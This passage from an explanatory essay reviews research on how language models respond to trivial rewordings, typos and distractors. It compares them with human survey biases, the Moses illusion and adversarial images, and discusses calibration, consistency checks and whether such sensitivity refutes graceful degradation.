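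The thesis proposes a new approach based on a conflict in training. For each wording, training calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter to make the correct answer more likely. Training normally averages these gradients. But for 57 per cent of the parameters, the gradients for at least two wordings pointed in opposite directions, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

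The figure of 57 per cent is lower than chance would produce. If the gradient directions for three wordings were random, at least two would disagree on 75 per cent of the parameters, and the share would be higher with more wordings. The gradients mostly agreed, but they conflicted enough to weaken the training.

One of the new methods, Prompt-TIES, resolves the conflict in three steps:

1. For each wording, it keeps only the largest proposed changes and sets the rest to zero.
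2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining changes to see whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the changes that agree with that direction.

Suppose three wordings produce changes of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3 to a parameter, and the first step keeps all three. An ordinary average gives +0.1. Because the total is positive, Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.3 and averages the other two, which gives +0.3. A second method, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random in the first step instead of dropping the smallest.

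When training adjusted all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance within questions (which *Brittlebench* also measures) with little loss of accuracy. Simply adding more wordings to the training data produced the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance.

Large studies of similar techniques for training a model on several tasks found that ordinary training did just as well once researchers had tuned it properly, which is a reason to be cautious about the new methods. The thesis tries to address this by comparing its methods with several strong alternatives.

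### Does the protection carry over?

A remedy is much less useful if it works only on the wordings and tasks that the model saw in training. In the thesis, tests on held-out datasets showed that the improvement from merging gradients carried over to new tasks. The benefits of consistency regularization and contrastive training did not carry over from training data to test data, because the models had learned to treat familiar wordings alike but had not learned to do so in general.

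Even the successful methods have been shown to help only with alternative wordings of an instruction, and they may not help with typing errors, irrelevant documents or a renamed database field. Howe and colleagues' adversarial training gives reason for caution, since it protected models from strings at the end of a text but not reliably from strings at the beginning.

Commercial developers may already be using their own remedies. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that deliberate training explains why calibration has generally improved in recent models while consistency and discrimination have improved little, but the companies keep their training methods secret. The newest models' lower sensitivity could come from greater general ability, training on varied prompts, or both. If it comes mostly from training on particular kinds of variation, the models would probably be more sensitive to kinds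 the developers did not anticipate.

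## Are people unaffected by changes that carry no meaning?

When we call a model's sensitivity to wording a defect, we usually assume that a person would do equally well with either version. Researchers seldom test this. More often they ask people whether an edit preserves the meaning, as *Brittlebench* did when it had experts review its typos. Someone could agree that every edited question means the same as the original and still make more mistakes answering the edited ones.

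Some studies don't involve people even as reviewers. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add distractors to school problems and then check that the answers had not changed. In one problem, Albert eats two large pizzas and two small ones, and the distractor gives the number of slices in a medium pizza. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 62 to 40 per cent on the altered problems. The study didn't give the problems to children, so it doesn't show whether they would ignore the distractors.

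### Survey answers

In 1941, Donald Rugg reported an American survey that asked one group whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy and another whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 62 per cent would not allow the speeches, but only 46 per cent of the second group would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found a large gap (*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 1981). But "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so people with mild views may have had a reason to answer differently.

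The order of questions matters too. In 1948, Americans were asked whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. About 37 per cent said yes if that question came first, and 73 per cent said yes if it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. Schuman and Presser still found a difference in 1980, of 55 per cent against 75. The earlier question doesn't change the meaning of the later one, but it reminds people of fairness. People filling in written surveys also tend to prefer options near the top of a list.

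In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families showed five biases of this sort. They altered questions from Pew Research polls and collected 50 answers to each version from each model. No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five biases, and every model changed its answers significantly when the questions contained typos. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but typos still changed its answers in three of the five groups of questions.

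Training chatbots on human feedback seems to have made the mismatch worse. The chat versions of Llama 2 mostly showed weaker forms of the wording biases than the original versions, but they reacted more to typos. Typos had a larger effect on the chat version in 23 of the 29 comparisons where they affected both versions.

The evidence on people is weaker than the evidence on models, because Tjuatja and colleagues ran no new tests on people. One of their question pairs also changes much more than a word, so anyone might reasonably answer the two versions differently. The original asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and the altered version asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden "in any way".

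Their evidence that people ignore typos comes from research on how people recognize words with letters out of place. But people can read jumbled words correctly and still be slowed down by them. Keith Rayner and colleagues measured this slowdown in *Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres* (2006). Students read normal sentences at about 255 words a minute, but slowed to 227 when letters inside the words were swapped and to 163 when the swap was at the beginning of the words. They still understood the sentences well. People with enough time may therefore stay accurate but read more slowly, which wouldn't show up in a study that records only their answers. GPT-4, which could restore sentences with far worse scrambling, is also evidence that being able to read damaged text doesn't mean being unaffected by it.

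### The age of the captain

The best-known human parallel to the kiwi problem comes from school mathematics. Pupils learn that a ship is carrying 20 sheep and 6 goats, and must give the captain's age. According to *I added the numbers, it's math!* (Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss, 2018), researchers in Grenoble gave this problem to first- and second-grade pupils in 1980, and most of them added the animals together. Rory Sutherland, a columnist for *The Spectator*, gives the details as 26 sheep, 10 goats and the year 1979, and reports that about three quarters of the pupils answered with a number.

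Molina and colleagues gave 48 pupils, with an average age of nine, five nonsense problems mixed with five ordinary ones. In one nonsense problem, Marko has 150 friends, Lukas has 23, and they give a party together. Pupils were asked how many songs they would sing. On average, pupils who took the test in a mathematics class gave an arithmetic answer to 2.87 of the five nonsense problems, compared with 2.33 for pupils who took it in a language class. With only 24 pupils in each class, the difference could easily be due to chance.

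The interviews afterwards are more informative. One pupil had added the numbers because "its math!", but saw that the question was nonsense as soon as the researcher read it aloud. Another, in the language class, started calculating, read the question again and crossed it out. Some pupils may also have given numerical answers because the researcher had told them to leave nothing blank.

The pupils' error resembles the models' subtraction of the small kiwis, because in both cases the usual form of a school problem suggests a calculation that the content doesn't justify. But we can't compare the error rates, because the kiwi problem has an answer and the captain problem doesn't.

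Studies of pupils solving ordinary problems with irrelevant details are a closer match. Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999), in *Working Memory and Intrusions of Irrelevant Information*, found that children who were poor at word problems remembered more of the irrelevant information and less of the relevant information than good solvers did. Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016) tested about 700 schoolchildren and found that nonverbal reasoning helped to predict who would solve problems with irrelevant information, but not who would solve problems without it. So distractors place an extra demand on children, but we can't tell from either finding how many points a typical child would lose on the problems that researchers give to models.

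### Moses and the ark

When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most say two, even though they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first studied this "Moses illusion" in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be impossible to answer, but people still gave the expected wrong answer to 52.3 per cent of the trick questions. The figure fell to 26.5 per cent when people had to judge whether a statement that began with "Moses" was true or false. The illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon.

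Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people answer "two" out of politeness, because they can see what the questioner meant. They offered several answers to choose from, including one saying that the question couldn't be answered in this form. Their 200 online participants still fell for 52.6 per cent of the trick questions. The rate was almost the same for questions where people later showed that they knew the relevant fact, so ignorance didn't explain the errors either.

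Money did not help much either. Students who gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one fell for 8.1 of 20 trick questions, compared with 9.6 for students without the incentive.

The Moses illusion is the reverse of sensitivity to trivial changes. Replacing Noah with Moses changes the correct answer, but people respond as if the question still said Noah. Still, the illusion is evidence against the idea that people respond to the exact meaning of a question and ignore its form.

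There is some evidence that people do better on these questions when the text is harder to read, presumably because they slow down. If so, changing the font can alter human accuracy. But I put little weight on this, because large replications failed to confirm a similar claim about difficult fonts and trick arithmetic questions.

### People and models on the same items

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested an assumption two of them had made in earlier work. The two had found that models did well on language-inference questions even when the instruction was irrelevant or misleading. They took this as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do, because they assumed people would do badly without a proper instruction.

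Researchers gave the same items to people and to four models, including GPT-4. Each item had a passage, an instruction and a second sentence, and required a yes or no answer. In the irrelevant version, a remark about something like fish stock replaced the instruction.

People did well when an irrelevant remark replaced the instruction, apparently by guessing that they should judge whether the second sentence followed from the passage. With a remark about Middle English, they scored 79 per cent, while GPT-4 scored 75, GPT-3.5 scored 67, and the two smaller models scored 83. People's accuracy varied less than the models' from one irrelevant remark to another.

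People and models responded differently to misleading instructions. When the instruction asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question. GPT-4 and one of the smaller models instead judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, as if the instruction had not changed. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, but inconsistently. The models were not sensitive enough here, because the new wording changed the task.

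The human results come from easy, hand-picked examples, and some items had as few as three participants. The researchers also excluded 93 people who finished suspiciously fast. This is normal practice, but people do sometimes rush, and excluding their hurried answers makes people look steadier.

*Sense and Sensitivity* also compares physicians directly with GPT-4o. Colorful language made both less accurate, but the physicians' accuracy fell by less. Neither study included models as strong as today's best, so how people compare with current models remains an open question.

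### Altered pictures

People and neural networks seem to differ more sharply on adversarial images, where a change that most people would dismiss as noise can make a network call a cat a dog. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also affect people. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then searched for changes that fooled all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

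Any visible change might make a picture harder to recognize, so as a control the researchers turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The upside-down pattern altered the networks' answers less than 1.5 per cent of the time. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up than when it was upside down, which suggests that its content misled them.

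In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two versions of one picture, each altered towards a different label. For example, they asked which of two nearly identical omelets looked more like a cat. The smallest changes moved each color value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

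| Test | People | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brief view, large changes | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the upside-down pattern | Fooled by 57 to 89% of the pictures |
| Cat or dog, large changes, no time limit | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with the upside-down pattern | Not reported |
| Choice between two versions, smallest changes, no time limit | Followed the change 52% of the time | Followed the change 85.3% of the time |

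In the last row, chance alone would give 50 per cent. The change therefore shifted people's choices by 2 points and the network's by about 35. Neither omelet was a cat, so people's choices weren't mistakes. The result shows that people pick up the same faint signal as the network, but it rarely determines what they see.

These figures may understate how easily altered pictures could fool people. The researchers searched for changes that worked on networks and then tried them on people, because nobody can run the same search on a brain. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with unlimited time might be highly vulnerable to some other changes. The geometry described by Ford and colleagues makes this conceivable, since people also make errors on noisy pictures, but no direct evidence supports it.

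### What a fair comparison needs

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from the study of language and child development. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they apparently expect things to fall but are too clumsy to show it when they handle toys. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

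One of Firestone's examples concerns graceful degradation. People can recognize an airplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the piece gets slightly smaller. Neural networks declined gradually on the same pieces, so they degraded more gracefully than people in this test. But the researchers had chosen the pieces by finding where people began to fail. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Christina Funke and colleagues instead chose pieces by finding where a network began to fail, and the network's accuracy collapsed too. They warn more generally that human bias can distort how researchers interpret such comparisons.

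For written questions, a fair comparison would have to deal with several differences:

- **Time and rereading.** The pupil who crossed out the nonsense question had read it twice. A model that must answer at once is more like a person who sees the question briefly, and a model that can write out its reasoning is more like one with time to check.
- **Instructions.** Both sides need the same explanation and the same examples. A person who writes the right answer in the wrong place usually gets credit from a human examiner, whereas a rigid scoring program may give a model none. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that such extra demands can hide a model's abilities.
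- **The input itself.** An extra space is barely visible to a person but can change a model's tokens. Faint print slows a person down, but a model that receives the text directly gets exactly the same tokens as before.
- **Repetition.** Researchers can give a model two versions of a question without any memory of the first. People remember, so most human studies compare groups. That makes it hard to say how often one person's answer would change, which is the figure that matters most in the studies of models.
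- **The choice of people.** Specialists, tired volunteers and children would set very different standards. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner argues that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

Meeting these conditions would tell us more about what models know, but it wouldn't make their failures in use matter less. A patient who gets bad advice because of a typo is no better off if the model would have given good advice under fairer conditions. Distinguishing what a model knows from how it performs is still useful when someone can change the conditions, for example by giving the model more time to reason.

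### Whose errors are easier to foresee?

People and models both respond to things that shouldn't matter, but often to different things. People react to a harsh word, a preceding question or the expectation that a mathematics problem needs a calculation, and they overlook a wrong name if it is close enough to the right one. Some of these influences also affect models. But a model's answer can also change because of details few people would think to check, such as a colon, a run of spaces or a letter inside a circle.

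It is also easier to tell which people are likely to waver. Earlier survey research found that people who are confident of their opinions react less to changes in a question. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their nine models, measuring uncertainty by the spread of each model's repeated answers. They found no detectable relation between uncertainty and how far the answers moved in seven models, and only a weak one in the other two.

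People can sometimes make sense of machine errors. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people could often guess which label a network had given to a strange picture when choosing from a list. But Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied greatly from picture to picture, and fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled the choice of pictures and labels. People may have been matching superficial features, such as color, to the few labels available.

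Human errors may also look predictable mainly because psychologists have studied them for so long. Webson and colleagues guessed wrong about how people would treat irrelevant instructions, and Speckmann and Unkelbach expected money to weaken the Moses illusion much more than it did. Survey researchers have catalogued the effects of wording since the 1940s, and their findings stay useful because people's habits change slowly. But a list of one model's weaknesses may be out of date when its successor appears a few months later.

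## Can users, or the model itself, tell when a failure is coming?

People can work around a tool's failures if they can see them coming. Suppose a clerk uses a program to fill in 100 forms. One program rejects ten of them with an error message, and the clerk does those by hand at six minutes each, which takes an hour. Another program fills in all 100 but gets three wrong without flagging them. To find the three, the clerk has to check every form, which takes three hours and 20 minutes at two minutes each. The second program fails less often but takes longer to use safely, because the clerk can't tell which forms it got wrong without checking them all.

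Aviation has had this problem for decades. In slides on cockpit automation, Brandt, Russell and colleagues describe aircraft systems that "rarely degrade gracefully" and leave pilots out of touch with events just when the automation fails.

### Poor advice from a flight-planning tool

The usual safeguard against brittle software is to let a person make the final decision. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, tested this safeguard with 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers who used a tool for rerouting flights.

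In the pilots' part of the experiment in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), ten pilots used each of three versions of the tool. With the simplest version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, altitudes and arrival time. A second version could also find the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain. The most automated version did all this and also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem.

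In one of the four test cases, the computer suggested a poor route because it treated the weather forecast as certain and made no allowance for a storm that moved differently. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, and the researchers wanted to see if a ready-made suggestion would keep them from using that knowledge.

Smith, McCoy and colleagues state in their report on the pilots, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With ten pilots per version, that presumably means four against one or eight against two, and four against one could easily be due to chance. The 1997 paper, which adds the dispatchers, concludes that an early suggestion can significantly change how people assess the situation and the alternatives.

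The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how this happens. In another case, where the computer's route was reasonable, pilots who drew their own had to study a detailed map to choose each waypoint. They noticed that one leg passed close to the forecast storm, and six of the ten took a wider detour. Most of the pilots who got a route from the computer looked only at the national map and decided it was fine. Smith and colleagues think "overreliance" is a shallow explanation, because the design changed what the pilots looked at. The pilots had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours, but their experience didn't obviously help.

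A chatbot resembles the most automated version of the flight planner, since it often gives a complete answer before the user has thought about the problem. But an instructor could explain the planner's weakness in one sentence, whereas nobody can tell users so simply which wordings will make a language model fail.

### What people infer from one answer

People often decide what to use a model for by trying it out. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the conclusions people draw from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

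People can wrongly infer from a model's correct answer that it will also solve a nearly identical problem. Llama 2 70B correctly worked out where a soccer player ended up after members of the team swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a problem with almost the same wording, but it failed.

A more capable model can mislead people more. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A user notices this, gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A stronger model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The user assumes it can do all of mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three types. It gets 200 of the 300 right, so a third of the answers the user receives are now wrong.

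To measure this effect, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' answers with people's expectations, which they estimated using a small language model trained on the survey. Let b be the probability a person gives to the model answering a question correctly. The score adds b for each question the model gets right and α(1 − b) for each one it gets wrong, then divides the sum by its highest possible value. A larger α gives errors more weight. Setting α to 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever success seems at least 50 per cent likely, and setting it to 99 suits a user who requires 99 per cent.

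| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50 per cent threshold and worst at the 99 per cent threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

The result at 99 per cent is weaker than it looks. The score there depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, and dividing by the highest possible total removes the effect of how many there were. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 an average chance of about 62 per cent of success on questions it got wrong, compared with 61 per cent for Alpaca. That one-point gap, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, may well be chance, and a model that makes fewer errors could still do less harm overall. The study does show that people were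 far too optimistic about the questions each model got wrong.

### Steadier answers, but no safe range

Users could rely on a model more safely if there were a range of easy questions on which it never failed. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a range in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. They used 15 natural phrasings for each of five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information.

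Models trained to follow instructions were generally steadier across phrasings than those that weren't, and the most powerful models were the steadiest. But performance still varied with phrasing on some questions, both easy and hard. Zhou and colleagues describe a user whose model fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =". They found no level of difficulty at which errors were improbable, except that GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

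However, some of the "easy" questions were hard. The researchers rated difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people expected the average person to fail. One "easy" geography question, which asked for the largest city within 27 kilometers of Toronto, scored about 92. Errors at the easy end of the geography test therefore don't show that models fail on simple questions. The failures on short anagrams are better evidence of that.

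A refusal is also a kind of warning, and refusals became rarer. The early models often avoided a question or gave output that nobody could mistake for an answer. GPT-4 almost never did, and in many of these cases it gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark the models' answers, and the markers often accepted wrong ones. They seldom did so on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where an answer is simple to check.

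These models are now obsolete, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but handpicked examples can't show how common such failures are. Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash made far fewer errors than its predecessor, but its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that the longer frontier models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency rather than a steady bias. Neither study repeats the comparison of easy and hard questions, so they leave open whether today's models have a safe range.

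### Near-ties as a warning

Even if a model rarely refuses to answer, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers might help predict failures. Software can often read these probabilities. If trivial input changes alter the answer mainly when the top two answers are nearly tied, as the account of token scores predicts, a small gap between their probabilities would be a useful warning.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*. They took French questions with fixed answer options and removed apostrophes, removed accents or added typing errors. In the heavier versions, removing apostrophes changed about 5 per cent of the words, and each of the other edits changed about 10 per cent. Six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models lost only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy on average. The researchers then sorted the questions that each model had originally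 answered correctly into four groups, according to the gap between its top two answers. In all six models, right answers became wrong most often in the group with the smallest gaps, and much less often where the gaps were large.

So a developer could use a small gap to decide which answers to check again. This may not work for every type of question, since Tjuatja and colleagues found little or no relation between uncertainty and instability in models' answers to opinion surveys. But the probabilities Lee and colleagues measured also became more spread out as they added distractors, which is another sign that a model's internal uncertainty gives some indication of when it is likely to fail.

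The probabilities can also mislead when the text contains errors. When Qwen3 14B gave its answer a probability between 40 and 50 per cent, it was right 51 per cent of the time on the original questions but only 34 per cent on the heavily edited ones, though its average confidence in that range was about 46 per cent in both cases. Few answers fall in this range, so chance may explain part of the difference. The model's overall calibration barely changed.

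### Stated confidence

Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities, but they can ask the chatbot how sure it is. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this stated confidence and nine other confidence measures on 11 models, including GPT-4o. When they reworded the instructions and the answer stayed the same, stated confidence typically varied by only one or two points out of 100 on the two question sets they report most fully.

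That steadiness is desirable only if confidence changes when the answer does. Xia and colleagues also gave each model the same prompt ten times and compared its stated confidence across the answers. Confidence differed by only 3 to 7 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged 61 points.

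A simulation in the same paper shows why good calibration doesn't solve this. It used a confidence score based only on how hard each question is, not on the model's answer. The score was almost perfectly calibrated and reached 0.83 on discrimination, because hard questions produce more errors. But if a model answers "Paris" to one wording of a question and "Lyon" to another, the score is the same for both answers.

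*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the components that produce a model's stated confidence responded to which answer the model had committed to, and hardly at all to whether it was correct. Replacing the model's wrong answer with another wrong answer of the same type lowered its confidence.

A model's stated confidence can also diverge from the probability it assigns to its answer. In 172 of 200 trials in *Not One Belief* (2026), a follow-up message raised the probability of Qwen2.5 7B's answer without raising the model's stated confidence. We therefore can't use the near-tie result to predict how confident a model will say it is.

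None of these experiments takes the questions whose answers change after a harmless rewording and compares the model's stated confidence before and after. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) measures both confidence and changed answers, but under deliberate attack. The results above suggest that stated confidence would often stay about the same when a rewording changes the answer, so the user would get no warning.

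### Asking in five wordings

Users can get their own warning of a failure by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers. In this invented example, a user asks three questions, each worded in five ways.

| Question | Correct answer | Answers to the five wordings | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the 9:40 train arrive after 35 minutes? | 10:15 | 10:15 all five times | No |
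| How many kiwis does Oliver have? | 190 | 190, 185, 190, 190, 185 | Yes |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney all five times | No |

The check catches the unstable answer about the kiwis but misses the error about Australia, which is the same in every wording.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. However they are worded, it gets 80 right and 8 wrong, and its wrong answer to each of those 8 stays the same. On each of the other 12, every wording independently has a 60 per cent chance of producing the right answer, and otherwise produces the same wrong one. A user who asks each question once will get 8 + 12 × 0.4 = 12.8 wrong answers on average.

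With five wordings, the answers to an unstable question all agree with probability 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9 per cent, so the check flags about 11 of the 12 unstable questions. Of the 89 answers that the user accepts without a warning, about 8.1 are wrong, nearly all of them the stable errors. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 12.8 to 9.1 per cent, which is a useful improvement but a much smaller one than catching 11 of 12 unstable questions suggests.

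Each wording should go into a separate conversation, because the model may repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation. The wordings also have to mean the same thing. Different answers may mean only that one wording was ambiguous, although a user would probably want to know that too.

### How many errors does rewording reveal?

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried a more thorough version of this check on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They varied the wording, the instructions and the settings for choosing words on factual questions the models had answered wrongly. With ten paraphrases, the models gave a correct answer in at least one variation for 62 per cent of the errors. For 36 per cent they never did, and for the remaining 2 per cent they expressed uncertainty at some point.

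A user who tries only five wordings would catch fewer failures. On a typical question that Gemma could get right in some form, only 17 per cent of the 30 paraphrases got the right answer, and for Llama the figure was 13 per cent. If each wording independently has that chance of success, four more tries after a wrong answer would produce at least one right answer 53 per cent of the time for Gemma and 43 per cent for Llama. The wrong answers may also differ from one another, which would give the user more warnings. The user shouldn't choose an answer by majority vote, because at these rates the right one would usually lose.

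Kim and colleagues also tried an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. When they included it among the variations, the share of errors that the model never corrected or expressed doubt about fell from 36 to 4 per cent. This is an encouraging result for such a simple change. However, a single expression of doubt in any variation was enough to remove an error from that share. The comparison also covers only questions that the model had got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the model would say "I don't know" to questions it could answer. If it did so often, it would give too many false alarms.

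### Errors that stay the same

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They asked the model each question 15 more times in the same wording and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. A method that looks for disagreement between answers rated other errors as more suspect than correct answers 82 to 92 per cent of the time, but did so for self-consistent errors only 36 to 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The method was bound to fail on these errors because the repeated answers agreed. Rewording the questions might have exposed some of them, because an answer can stay the same when a question is repeated and still change when it is reworded.

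In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors. If that pattern continues, checking for disagreement will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. In the example with 100 questions, the check removes 37 per cent of the errors. If a better model always gets six of the 12 unstable questions right and is otherwise the same, the check removes only 22 per cent.

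Asking a different model can help with the errors that remain. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This result comes from one pair of older models on short factual questions, and newer models may share more mistakes. A second model also makes its own errors, so when the two disagree, the user still has to find out which is right.

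## Does sensitivity to trivial changes refute graceful degradation?

People who distrust language models often go straight from the fact that a typo can change an answer to the conclusion that these models are as brittle as older automation. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. When the input to a graceful system changes a little, its output changes only a little.
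2. Rewording a question, misspelling a word or adding an irrelevant sentence is a little change.
3. Such changes sometimes alter a general model's output a great deal.
4. So general models do not degrade gracefully.
5. So general training has only moved automation's sharp edges to new places.

Graceful degradation means that performance should decline in proportion to difficulty. It does not require that a system's output never jump, since a system with only a few possible outputs has to switch between them somewhere. A perfect program for enforcing a 2-kilogram limit on parcels accepts one at 1,999 grams and rejects one at 2,001, and nobody would call it brittle. A trivial change adds no difficulty, so it should not lower a graceful system's performance. The parcel program meets this standard because it is correct on both sides of the limit, while a model that subtracts five small kiwis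 does not.

Large changes in output do occur in individual answers, but they are rare in the averages of strong models. In *Brittlebench*, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points. Yet in Hua and colleagues' tests, switching templates probably changed whether the answer was right on 5 to 15 per cent of questions. Such reversals count against the strong claim about graceful degradation but not the weak one, which is only about averages.

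### Small by whose measure?

A defender of the models can reply that these changes are small only to people. Replacing ordinary letters with circled ones leaves a sentence readable but changes almost all the tokens the model receives, while inserting "not" reverses the meaning but leaves nearly all of them unchanged. If the change was large for the model, a large response might be proportionate.

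*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) gives this reply some support. GPT-4's success at counting items in a list depended on what the items were, and on whether the item to be counted made up about half of the list or about 70 per cent. The paper concludes that intuitions formed by dealing with people are a very unreliable guide to which changes should "make no difference" to a language model.

But people use these models because the models accept ordinary language, so it is fair to judge them by ordinary meaning. If a model fails after a change that leaves the ordinary meaning intact, that failure is a defect, even if an engineer could prove that the change was a very strong signal to the model.

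If the defence is right and a model responds in proportion to its own measure of distance, that distance should predict which edits change the answer. *PSF-Med* (2026) looked for such a link in models that answer questions about medical images. It compared each question with its paraphrase using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Less similar pairs produced different answers slightly more often, but the correlation was only −0.09, so similarity accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

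The type of rewording was a much better guide. Answers changed in 25 to 35 per cent of cases when the paraphrase altered how the question referred to presence or absence, and in 10 to 15 per cent when it rearranged the grammar. Replacing single words with synonyms changed answers least often. *PSF-Med* had excluded paraphrases that reversed the question, so the rewording of presence or absence did not justify a different answer. A careful user could at least learn to expect trouble with this kind of rewording.

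Embeddings of meaning may not capture the distance that matters inside a model. Liu and Chu measured larger internal distances for typing errors than for paraphrases, and typing errors do more harm. So the defence has some support when we compare broad kinds of edit. But until somebody finds a distance that predicts individual failures, calling an edit "large for the model" adds little to the fact that the answer changed.

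### Near the limit, or anywhere?

Another objection is that brittleness in Woods's sense concerns events that push a system past its boundary. A slightly reworded question is an ordinary input, so a failure there may be a different defect, one that doesn't depend on how close the system is to its boundary.

Whether it is different depends on which questions fail. If a bridge can carry exactly 10 tonnes, a lorry weighing 9.999 tonnes can cross safely, but adding a 2-kilogram parcel makes the bridge give way. The parcel is trivial, but the lorry was already almost at the limit. Similarly, a question can be almost too hard for a model, so that a typo is enough to make the model fail.

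This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that edits did the most damage when the model's top two answers were nearly tied. If most failures are like this, Woods's terms describe them well, and trivial edits are useful for finding out how many everyday questions lie close to the boundary. But some failures look more like the loose wire. A single typo sometimes made Gemma 2 2B miss a word it had ranked first, although some of those cases may also have been near-ties.

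The distinction affects what developers should do. Making a model more capable fixes failures on tasks near the limit of its ability, at least until users give it harder tasks. Failures caused by an isolated defect can persist in even a very capable model until someone finds the defect.

### A smooth average of sudden failures

Suppose a company uses a model for 100 tasks. The first task fails completely when the noise in the input reaches level 1, the second at level 2, and so on up to 100. The company's success rate falls smoothly from 100 per cent to zero, one percentage point at a time. But a person who depends on task 40 sees perfect results up to level 39 and only failures from level 40.

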